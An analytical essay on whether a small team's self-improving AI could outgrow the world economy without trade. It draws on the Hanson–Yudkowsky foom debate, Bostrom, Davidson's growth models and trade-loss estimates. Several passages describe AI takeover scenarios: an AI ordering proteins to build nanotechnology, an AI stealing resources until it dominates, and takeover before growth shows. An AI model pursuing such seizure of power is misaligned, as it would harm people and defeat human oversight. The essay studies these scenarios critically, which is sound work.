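# Whether a small team's AI could outgrow the world economy without trade

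## The small project in a basement and the objection from trade

A local takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capability within one project that leaves the rest of the world behind. In the best-known version, a small team writes a program that can improve its own code. Each improvement makes the program a better programmer, so it can improve itself further, and within weeks it goes from less able than one person to more able than everyone else put together. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". In the local version, the explosion would happen in one place, so whoever ran the project, or the program itself, could end up in control of the world.

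The objection from trade comes from economics and uses four terms. *Specialization*, or the division of labour, means that each producer makes a few things well and exchanges them for the rest. A dentist fills teeth all day and pays a mechanic to fix her car. *Autarky* means producing everything one needs without trading. A family that grew its own food, wove its own cloth and bought nothing would work hard and stay poor. A *spillover* is the benefit that others get from an innovation without paying its inventor. For example, one café owner experiments until she finds a breakfast that people will queue for, and the café across the road copies the menu. *Doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Savings that earn 7% a year double in about ten years.

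Firms, cities and nations owe much of their wealth to specialization and get most of their new ideas from other people. A project that cuts itself off loses both, while everyone else keeps trading and copying ideas. It should therefore grow more slowly than the world economy, and because it also starts out tiny, it would never catch up.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, raised this kind of objection in November and December 2008. He was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

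Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its risks were already worth working on. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson opened on 12 November with a thought experiment about tools. Suppose engineers use tool A to improve tool B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. Each gain then helps with the next, and if the loop is short and the links are strong, the whole set may improve quickly for a while. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He wrote that such storms usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

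Hanson imagined a venture capitalist receiving a business plan from a firm named UberTool. The firm has found a promising set of tools and wants millions to improve them rapidly. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements for its own tool-builders until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

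Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. It is hard to think of a better start for an UberTool, because Engelbart understood early what the most powerful invention of his century could do, saw that computer tools would improve one another, and ran a skilled team on that plan for years. Yet the team had displaced nobody when he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his people dispersed. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have traveled forward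 in time to see modern software.

One team is weak evidence, and Engelbart did not follow the UberTool plan. He demonstrated his inventions in public, and Hanson grants that Engelbart never talked of taking over the world. The case is relevant to whether better tools let a small team improve radically faster than its surroundings, but it is a poor test of what secrecy would do.

Yudkowsky accepted the verdict on Engelbart but disputed the lesson drawn from it. He wrote on 26 November that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to be UberTool, because his loop was too weak. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of thinking, such as cutting and pasting text. If he overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's labour goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%, since the hard part of writing happens in brain processes that no word processor helps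 with. Such a gain does little to produce the next one. Yudkowsky compared it to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A compiler set to optimize its own code gets 50% faster, but only once.

Yudkowsky expressed this with a number from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, *k* is the number of further neutrons that each neutron releases. Here it measures how much further improvement each gain brings about. A first gain *g* leads to a second gain *kg*, then *k*²*g*, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the gains add up to a finite total, *g*/(1 − *k*). If *k* is above 1, they keep growing. A small difference in *k* matters greatly near 1, as in his comparison of a nuclear pile with *k* at 0.9994 and one with *k* at 1.0006.

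His figures for the human case come close to Hanson's own position. If a team makes itself 50% more productive, and that gain brings a further 10%, and that in turn brings 1%, the team ends up about two thirds more productive than it began, while the world outside has a thousand times as many brains. The team also gets most of what it uses from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it depends on, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its total progress by 0.5%, too small a change to notice.

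Yudkowsky agreed that a firm of human engineers, which gets nearly all its technology from the rest of the economy, cannot outgrow that economy. He thought an AI could, because an UberTool that was itself a mind might take over more and more of the intellectual labour that outsiders now perform. Most of what drives its improvement would then happen inside the project. The two men disagreed about whether an AI could really take over that much of the world's work, which is a question about trade as much as about computers.

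On 16 November, Hanson had already listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor beats the others. Two of them are the basis of the objection from trade, because both narrow that gap. When firms need inputs from one another, the winner shares its gains with its suppliers, and when information leaks, rivals copy the best design. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought recursivity, together with the way each win helps to bring the next, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should build on their own wins any better than human tool teams do.

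### The brain in a box

On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky stated his claim in full. He expected that at some point in the development of AI there would be a fast and local increase in capability, taking weeks or hours, which he called "foom". The AI would become far smarter than anything around it and would quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds objects molecule by molecule. He suggested that a program without hands might get there by ordering custom proteins over the Internet from firms that deliver in seventy-two hours. He noted that most critics of the scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

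The scenario's nickname is at least a few days older. In a comment under his Engelbart post of 26 November, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was already exploding relative to the rest of the biosphere, and that the question for people was whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could do the same relative to human society. In 2011 he told an audience that he had stolen the phrase from someone else, whom he did not name.

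That audience had gathered on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, to hear the two men debate in person. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky described a team much like the AI projects of the day, working in a basement, that combines its own deep new insights with published ones and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson answered that lone inventors who beat the whole world, like Captain Nemo with his submarine, belong in fiction. Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, and many more were undecided. Hanson counted this as a win but added that it probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

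In his written summary a few days later, he stated the dispute more sharply than either man had on stage. He wrote that it depended entirely on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If a few of them are huge, the team that finds one might search for the next more efficiently than all other teams combined. He would not count the speed of computer chips, or a program's ability to edit its own code, as such advantages, because every competing team has them. This restriction is fair, because an advantage that everybody shares speeds up the whole field without putting the leader further ahead.

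Hanson did allow for one route to a sudden local lead. In whole-brain emulation, engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. The model is useless until it is correct, and then it works as well as a person, so the first team to finish could jump ahead if computing were already cheap enough to run many copies. He thought computing would more likely still be expensive at that point.

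### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the scenario at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He plotted the ability of one project's system against time and marked several levels. At the "human baseline" the system matches a typical adult who has the usual information sources and technological aids. At "the crossover" the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. At the "civilization baseline" it equals the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom distinguished a fast takeoff (minutes to days), a moderate one (months or years) and a slow one (decades or centuries), and thought fast or moderate more likely than slow. He expected one project to gain a decisive advantage and become a "singleton", a single power that rules everything, unless there was extensive collaboration beforehand. He thought rivals would probably trail by years,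 as nations did with nuclear weapons and rockets.

Hanson replied to the book the same year on Overcoming Bias, noting that the two baselines on Bostrom's graph are flat. Apparently the project shares none of its innovations, and everyone else's tools hardly improve during the takeoff. If those tools keep improving, the level the project has to pass keeps rising too. Hanson also complained that Bostrom assumes, without arguing for it, that a local explosion is likely enough to be worth 300 pages. He doubted that one small project could improve the thousands of software modules that general ability seems to need.

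In *Foom & Doom 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes (2025) defends the old basement scenario, in which a small team's AI rises to superintelligence in days to months with very little compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. He reports that most AI safety researchers now consider this somewhere between extremely unlikely and already refuted. His main argument is that one brain design, simple enough to fit in a small genome, enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets, so a comparably simple algorithm may exist that nobody has found yet. He guesses that it would run on something like one gaming graphics card. A commenter objected that several quite different designs now match the transformer, the design behind current language models, without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale.

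The objection from trade applies to a project of any size that tries to outgrow the rest of the world on its own, including a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its day), although a project with more money and people starts less far behind.

### Speed, locality and self-sufficiency

Arguments about foom tend to mix up three questions: whether AI progress will be fast, whether it will be local, and whether the leader could do without trade. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint at Jane Street, saying that Hanson seemed to switch between denying that machines could be vastly more capable than people and saying that many teams would reach that level together.

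Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast. He had written in 2008 that the next change in the pace of growth might leave the world economy doubling every week to month, which is far faster than most forecasts of rapid AI progress. But he disputed that one team could have that growth to itself. A member of the Jane Street audience asked whether a shorter climb, from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability, made a local outcome more likely. Hanson said yes, if all other speeds stayed the same, but what counts is the speed of the climb relative to everything around it. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about four thousandfold in a year, and a project that took that year to make the climb would then face competitors that had changed beyond recognition.

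Locality differs from self-sufficiency, since a project could pull ahead of everyone while trading with them every day. Even the projects in these scenarios are not fully isolated. UberTool sells a few patents. Yudkowsky's basement team starts from published research, and its AI downloads much of human knowledge from the Internet and gets its proteins by courier. These projects take from the world and give back as little as they can. Hanson had criticized the wish for self-sufficiency in general terms in his essay "Dreams of Autarky", which he returned to during the 2008 debate. In his answer to Bostrom, he applies that criticism to this kind of one-way arrangement. Isolation may stop others from building on the project's gains, he argues, but it also stops the project from earning revenue that would help it grow.

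## How fast a small project would have to grow

To outgrow the world, a project has to end up producing more than everyone else combined. Let *P* be its yearly output and *R* that of the rest of the world, and let the two grow at constant rates *p* and *r*. The project draws level after a time

*t* = ln(*R*/*P*) / (*p* − *r*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction measures how far behind the project starts. Because it is a logarithm, starting size matters less than one might expect, and a project ten times smaller needs only 3.3 more doublings. The bottom is the gap between the two growth rates. If the project grows no faster than everyone else, it never catches up.

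Large economies grow at similar rates, so one would take a long time to outgrow the rest. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking built on the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts, puts world output in 2026 at just over $128 trillion, with the United States at $32.64 trillion and China at $21.55 trillion. The same forecasts, as reported in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026), have the world growing by 3.1% this year, the United States by 2.3% and China by 4.5%. At those rates, the American share of world output would shrink, and China would need about a century to produce more than the rest of the world combined. The IMF already expects China's growth to slow next year. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers'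 *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper. That means its growth averaged just under two percentage points a year less than the rest of the world's over those 45 years.

### Twenty doublings, eleven, or fewer than two

The table applies the formula to a small project that produces $100 million a year, a frontier lab with revenue of $70 billion, and the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. It assumes that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3.1% a year, but this hardly affects the results outside the last column.

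| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling time to finish in four weeks | To finish in one year | To finish in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small project, $100 million | 20.3 | 1.4 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| Frontier lab, $70 billion | 10.8 | 2.6 days | 34 days | 11 months |
| United States, $32.64 trillion | 1.5 | 18 days | 7.5 months | 5 years |

Economists who take rapid AI growth seriously discuss much slower rates. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth above 30% a year, which means doubling every 2.6 years or faster. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a 2001 paper by Hanson that estimates growth of 45% a year, or a doubling in a little under two years, if AI can do every human task. If the small project grew 45% a year while everyone else stayed at 3.1%, it would need 41 years to catch up, and the lab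 would need 22 at the same rate.

Even those rates are uncertain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that explosive growth is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it. The open questions it lists include regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. These rates are also for a whole economy, and if the whole economy speeds up, *r* rises along with *p* and the project needs more doublings to gain the same ground. Hanson's 2008 guess allowed for a world economy that doubles every month. In that case, the small project would need 12 doublings in a year to keep pace and 20 more to catch up, or one about every 11 days.

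The frontier lab's $70 billion in revenue also overstates its size. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* defines GDP as the sum of the value that each producer adds, which leaves out what producers pay one another for inputs. If the lab spends half of its revenue on chips, electricity and rented computers, its contribution to GDP is $35 billion and it needs one more doubling.

A single extra doubling changes little. It matters more that the revenue comes from trade. A lab that stopped selling would keep its machines, staff and models but have no income to add to them. Sales are also limited, because customers can't spend more out of a year's income than they produce that year. To overtake the rest of the world, the lab would have to make a great deal for its own use or buy other people's assets.

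### Growth that speeds up with size

When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it will still be eight times the size in a century. So a leader can't increase its relative lead through exponential growth alone unless its rate is higher than everyone else's.

A small project's growth rate might rise as the project gets larger. More people have more ideas, and ideas raise output. For most of history, extra output also fed more people, and this feedback loop slowly accelerated growth over thousands of years. According to an essay from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the pattern reversed in the last century or so, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do all human work would restore the loop, because an economy could spend its output on building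 more workers.

Davidson took this loop as his starting point in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative, written for the research organization Forethought. He describes each country's output with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant that has nothing to do with Yudkowsky's neutron count. Under ordinary exponential growth, output rises each year by a fixed fraction of itself. Here the fraction is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and each increase in size raises the growth rate again. Growth of this kind is called superexponential.

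Suppose one country is eight times the size of another, and *k* is set so that the larger one starts out growing at 3% a year. The smaller one then starts at under 0.4%. The ratio of their sizes rises from 8 to about 18 after 20 years and about 70 after 30. Shortly after year 33, the formula gives the larger country infinite output. No real economy can reach infinite output, so the equation can only describe a period before some limit takes hold.

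In a footnote to the essay, Davidson gives another way to see why a lead widens. Suppose one country's output is 50% larger than another's. At 3% growth, that puts it 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but the gap in output grows. Once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. So his argument needs output to double every couple of years at some point. He thinks that at the limits of technology, output might double in weeks, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

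Under this equation, the larger of two economies with the same *k* grows faster, so a $100 million project with the world economy's *k* would grow about 1.3 million times more slowly than the world. Just to match the world's growth rate, it would need a *k* about 1.3 million times higher. Yudkowsky's case for foom amounts to the claim that a self-improving mind would have such a *k*. Nothing in Davidson's equation supports this, since he uses the same *k* for every country.

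### Why half of world output is the threshold

The equation treats each country as if it grew only from its own resources. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, their growth rate depends on their combined size, so "bigger trading blocs grow faster".

If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger economy pulls ahead. Suppose America, with 25% of world output, goes it alone while the other 75% trade with one another and have the same technology. The rest of the world is three times as large and so starts out growing three times as fast. If it starts at 3% a year and America at 1%, America's share falls to 14% in 20 years and to under 5% in 30. To outgrow everyone else without trading, a country must first have more than half of world output. With less, it grows more slowly than the rest of the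 world and its share shrinks.

Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could reach half through trade. If talks failed, its share would shrink toward zero, so it would be badly placed to demand more than a proportional share of the gains. There is also an obvious fair deal, which keeps everyone's share the same, and he points out that the United States has not reached a majority through trade in the past hundred years.

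A country would need at least half of world output after a break in trade. Davidson grants that no country makes everything it needs, and he imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. Because all lose the same proportion, a country with 60% of world output keeps that share. But the losses might not be equal. If that country's output fell to a third of its former level while the others, still trading among themselves, fell only to two thirds, its share would drop to about 43%.

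A group of countries can reach half of world output more easily than a single country can. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half, and he thinks such a bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it kept its technology from spreading, which he expects to be hard. The bloc gets its size by trading with more partners, the opposite of what UberTool or the basement team does.

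Such a bloc may not hold together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, 51 of whom form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody start. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop its own citizens from splitting off. That power doesn't help a firm, because it belongs to the government. In an appendix, Davidson considers a single company and thinks its success is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible", depending on how fast its machines could build more machines.

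### Did Britain's share rise eightfold?

A country with a quarter of world output would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's to reach half. Davidson suggests that AI might do this for the leading country, citing Britain, whose share of world output he says rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the present ratio of 1 to 3 would become 8 to 3, and the United States would produce about 73% of the total. China, which now produces about a fifth of world output, would reach two thirds with the same relative growth.

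The eightfold figure covers 1500 to 1900, not just the industrial revolution. Davidson gives Britain's share as 1% at the start of that period and 8% at the end. Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to about 1760, so roughly 260 of those 400 years came before it. The two end points don't show how much of the rise came after 1760. If the share had grown at a steady percentage rate, it would have been nearly 4% by 1760 and would then have doubled by 1900. If American output doubled relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would be 2 to 3. That would give the US 40% of world output, which is below the threshold.

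The starting figure is also weak. Such long-run estimates go back largely to the economic historian Angus Maddison, who warned in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) that the evidence before 1820 is thinner and the "element of conjecture bigger". Stephen Broadberry, another economic historian, writes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's data for the years before 1870 contained a good deal of "guesstimation". Rounding alone matters with a number this small, since a true share of 0.6% in 1500 would make the rise thirteenfold and one of 1.4% would make it less than sixfold.

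An eightfold rise over four centuries needs a growth gap of only about half a percentage point a year. The argument from Britain therefore depends on AI producing a rise of that size within a few years or decades. That could happen, since AI that does all human work would be a larger change than the steam engine, but Britain's record can't show that it will. Britain's share also peaked at 8% in these figures, far below half, and it reached that peak while trading with much of the world.

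The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rose faster than Britain. Their combined share of world output went from 1.9% in 1820 to 21.7% in 1913, according to Maddison's figures as quoted in Silicon Canals, an online magazine. That is more than an elevenfold increase in under a century, which makes them a better precedent for speed. But these countries grew by taking in millions of immigrants and settling a great deal of land, so their rise is weak evidence about a producer that keeps to itself.

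### Winning without outgrowing anyone

A struggle for control may depend on what an actor can take, which output doesn't measure. Hanson allowed for this in *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy of emulated brains. In a passage reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he describes a small team whose AI becomes better than the rest of the world put together at "key tasks of theft or innovation". The AI then makes or steals more resources until it is the stronger side.

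To outgrow the rest of the world, a project has to create more than $128 trillion of new yearly output. If it steals existing output instead, it needs control of only about $64 trillion a year, because whatever it gains the others lose. It also doesn't have to wait for factories to be built.

Hanson did not think any of this likely. He argued that everyone else, including other AIs, would also be innovating, stealing and guarding against theft. A small team would therefore have to beat the combined efforts of a much larger world whether it tried to get ahead by theft or by growth. Defences against theft can fail suddenly at one weak point, though, whereas growth has to continue for twenty doublings.

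Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress then associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, made a broader case against the yardstick in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He argues that better AI would cause both this and faster economic growth, but that the two may require different abilities and follow after different delays. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI that can do a large share of jobs more cheaply than people, followed by years of building factories and robots. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be too expensive to automate many jobs and still be the power behind a political faction.

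Kokotajlo also describes a case in which rival superpowers hoard their best AI research, and world output doesn't speed up because nobody sells the technology that would make it grow faster. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* adds that very capable systems could exist without making everybody rich if governments keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine.

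His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on much the same path it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Maddison's figures, again as Silicon Canals quotes them, also support his argument, though he doesn't make this point himself. In 1820 Western Europe still produced only 23.6% of world output, while Asia without Japan produced 56.2%.

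Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is far from perfect, and it fits a small isolated project worst of all. The conquerors were whole states with merchants, navies and ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and they gained power partly by taking over trade. But they did not need half of world output before they conquered. He considers the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to take over, so some economic growth should appear first. He answers that by the time AI has automated, say, 30% of human tasks, enough to affect world output, it may also have automated enough for a takeover.

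He concedes that his arguments are not conclusive and that growth might still come first. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he agreed that the output of the leading countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would probably speed up there first. He thought the market value of the leading AI projects would also be better than world output. But market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn from its customers, so it would be little use for judging a project that planned to have no customers.

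## What a producer loses by cutting itself off from trade

A project that plans to have no customers has no income, so it must make whatever it needs. Nine years before he debated Yudkowsky, Hanson argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999, revised 2001) that people who expect dramatic new technology also expect too much self-sufficiency in the world it brings. He counted himself among those people and was looking for a bias they shared.

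### The futurists' bias

Hanson points out that a living cell makes most of what it needs, and a body needs little more than air, water, food and some warmth. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that met nearly all their own needs. Then towns began to specialize, followed by regions and whole countries. Shops now sell goods assembled far away from parts made elsewhere. Hanson writes that the benefits of specialization far outweigh the cost of all this seemingly extravagant transport, partly because specialists who work near one another are much better at improving what they do.

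He suspects that human intuition is out of date. When people imagine the future, they may unconsciously picture the self-sufficient tribe their ancestors lived in. He sees a similar blindness in people's readiness to restrict foreign trade without realizing how much of their wealth depends on it.

For half a century, enthusiasts for space colonies had believed that settlement was a decade or two away and would resemble the European settlement of the Americas. But farming communities then made most of what they used, and European farming methods worked in America. A space colony could exchange data with Earth but import only a tiny part of its materials. Hanson notes that a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, and that hardly anyone wants one.

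Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea of nanotechnology, imagined a factory the size of a refrigerator that could make any consumer product from a design and a few chemicals. Hanson points out that manufacturing took about 15% of American GDP at the time, and manufacturing equipment only about 5%. Control over single atoms would make the equipment cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, one machine would have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors without help, which would require far better AI than existed then.

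Hanson saw human-like AI as another dream of autarky. Ordinary software did a narrow job cheaply but was expensive to adapt, so firms left work that needed common sense to people. A program that could pass for a human in conversation would depend much less on its surroundings. Hanson expected software as a whole to become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build such a program. That forecast now looks wrong, since a single language model can converse about almost anything. But general ability has not made AI companies self-sufficient. They train these models on other people's writing and run them on chips that other firms make.

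He used "local singularity" to mean a local takeoff. He argued that it would require a field of technology in which a small group could keep making progress without advances from other fields, and in which that progress alone would let the group take over the world. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

The charge of bias proves little, because explaining why people believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. When a reader on a mailing list objected that political coups were a precedent for a sudden takeover, Hanson replied in *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) that he found it hard to take seriously the fear of a small lab taking over, and that he had been trying to explain why others had such different intuitions.

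Hanson concedes that a high degree of autarky is physically possible. He doubts that people will choose it, because small groups that trade remain far more capable than small groups that don't. He compares autarky to the daydream of moving to a tropical island, which very few people act on. That comparison assumes that people cut themselves off to live better. A team that wanted control of the world might accept a large loss of income, so the size of the loss matters, and Hanson doesn't estimate it.

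### Why specialists produce more

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop. Ten workers who divided the job into steps made about 48,000 pins a day between them. Working separately and without training, he thought, none of them could have made twenty a day. He gave three reasons: practice makes people quicker, they lose no time switching between jobs, and it is easier to invent a machine for one simple step than for a whole trade. He added that the size of the market limits how far people can specialize. For example, a village that buys a hundred pins a year can't employ someone full-time to sharpen them.

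The economist Allyn Young took this further in 1928. He pointed out that nobody would make a hammer to drive a single nail, and that specialized equipment generally pays for itself only if there is enough work for it. A larger market makes more of this equipment worthwhile. The equipment lowers costs and raises incomes, which enlarges the market again. By this reasoning, a project that leaves the world market loses the tools and suppliers that only a large market can support.

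Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that coordination costs, rather than market size, often limit how finely work is divided. A large American city has many pediatricians who do much the same work, though they could specialize further. When more people share a job, they have to communicate, some may shirk, and one of them can hold up the rest. A team stops dividing its work when these costs outweigh the gains. A small group that coordinates unusually well could therefore divide its work more finely than other groups of its size. Copies of one AI program might be such a group, but they could still divide the work only among themselves.

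### A formula for the loss

Economists define a country's gains from trade as the income it would lose if all its foreign trade stopped. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a large family of standard models this depends on only two numbers:

income without trade / income with trade = *λ*^(1/*θ*).

Here *λ* is the home share, the fraction of a country's spending that goes to its own goods. The trade elasticity, *θ*, measures how strongly buyers turn away from imports when the cost of trading rises. With *θ* = 5, a 1% rise in that cost reduces imports by about 5% relative to purchases of home goods. If *θ* is high, foreign goods are easy to replace and a country loses little by going without them.

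The formula follows from the simplest of these models. Each country makes a fixed quantity *Q* of one distinctive good and sells it at a price *p*. The average price its buyers pay, across home and foreign goods, is *P*. The home share is *λ* = (*p*/*P*)^(−*θ*), so *p*/*P* = *λ*^(−1/*θ*). The country's real income, meaning the goods its income *pQ* can buy, is *pQ*/*P*, or *Q* times *λ*^(−1/*θ*). If trade stops, people buy only home goods, so *λ* is 1 and real income is just *Q*. Dividing this by real income with trade gives the formula.

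*The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare 2018) uses a *θ* of 5 in its main calculation and values from 2 to 12 in others. The value of 5 is the median in a review of earlier estimates. The table gives the share of income that a producer would lose by giving up trade.

| Share spent on home goods | Loss if *θ* = 2 | Loss if *θ* = 5 | Loss if *θ* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
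| 1% | 90% | 60% | 32% |
| One millionth | 99.9% | 94% | 68% |

Only the top row is close to anything economists have observed, and the losses of 60% and 94% are far from it. Americans spent about 92% of their money on domestic goods in 2014, which implies they would lose 1.7% without trade if *θ* is 5. Belgium, a small country that trades a great deal, spent more than 30% on imports and would lose 7.7%.

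The formula also assumes that *θ* stays constant from free trade to no trade. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare warn that the demand for imports may be much less elastic near autarky. A country can easily give up foreign wine, but it may have no substitute for the last few imports it still buys. In *New Trade Models, New Welfare Implications*, Melitz and Redding (2015) showed that even small departures from the models' assumptions make the elasticity vary, so that the two numbers no longer determine the loss. If *θ* falls as trade shrinks, the loss is larger than the table implies.

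### The American embargo and the opening of Japan

Countries almost never stop trading altogether, so there are few direct tests. The United States came close in 1808. Britain and France were at war and were seizing neutral ships, so in December 1807, at President Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in American ones. The embargo lasted 14 months. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2005) uses monthly prices to estimate the embargo's cost.

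Exports of American goods fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808. Imports fell by only about half, partly because Congress let ships already abroad bring goods home. By June 1808, the prices of cotton, flour, tobacco and rice, which made up two thirds of exports, had fallen by about 27% on average. Import prices had risen by about a third by March 1809.

Irwin valued America's 1807 trade in goods and shipping services at the embargo's prices and found that the imports were worth $47 million more than the exports and shipping. He subtracted about $14 million, mostly for customs revenue on the trade that continued and for people's ability to make or buy other things instead. That left a loss of $33 million, or about 5% of the year's national product, with a range from 4.2% to 5.5%. Exports and shipping had been about 13% of national product before the embargo.

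The adjustment for substitution is partly guesswork, because nobody recorded what Americans consumed. Irwin (2001), an earlier working paper with the same title, put the loss much higher, at 8%. Neither figure covers complete autarky, because some trade continued.

Imports were 12.5% of national product in 1807. With a *θ* of 5, the formula predicts a loss of 2.6% from ending all trade, about half of what Irwin found for an embargo that did not quite end trade. One likely reason is that people and equipment take time to move into new work, so a sudden break causes a larger loss at first than it does later. American factories that competed with imports did not increase their output in 1808, according to an industrial index that Irwin cites, though it leaves out small workshops and households.

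The embargo is also relevant to Hanson's doubt that people would choose autarky. The House of Representatives approved it by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 members voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Britain had not changed its policy toward American ships by then.

Japan opened to foreign trade in the late 1850s, after more than 200 years of self-imposed isolation, and had virtually free trade within seven years. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, asked how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53, while still closed, to afford what it could have consumed with trade.

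One study estimated Japan's gain from trade by valuing the goods it later traded at the prices that held during its isolation. If Japan exported silk that would have sold for 100 at the old prices and received goods that would have cost 180, it gained at most 80. The true gain is smaller if Japan had to give up other output to make the extra silk. The study found a gain of at most 8 to 9% of GDP. An earlier study suggested as much as 65%, but it relied mainly on how far prices changed and did not combine this with how much Japan traded.

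The low figure is more convincing, because a large change in a good's price matters little if people buy little of it. But it covers only the benefit of exchanging goods. Bernhofen and Brown chose trade data from the late 1860s to the mid-1870s because Japan had not yet begun to import foreign production methods on a large scale, so their estimate leaves out what Japan gained from outside ideas.

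### Why a small producer loses more

The United States in 1808 and Japan in the 1850s each had millions of people who went on trading with one another, so the surprisingly small loss of 5 or 9% from giving up nearly all foreign trade weakens the objection from trade less than it seems to. A country that closes its borders keeps its farmers, blacksmiths, merchants and doctors, and gives up only the specialists who live abroad. A household that stopped trading would have to do all of those jobs itself.

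The formula accounts for this difference through the home share. If trade cost nothing and buyers everywhere had the same tastes, each producer would spend on its own goods a fraction equal to its share of world output. The small project, with $100 million of output, produces slightly less than one millionth of the world total, so with a *θ* of 5 it would lose 94% of its income by cutting itself off. A frontier lab with $70 billion of output would lose 78%. These figures are extrapolations that treat a firm as a miniature country able to make everything it needs, only less efficiently.

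Even so, a 94% loss would delay the project by less than a week if its output doubled every 1.4 days. The project would have about a seventeenth of its former output, so it would need four more doublings on top of the 20 it already needed.

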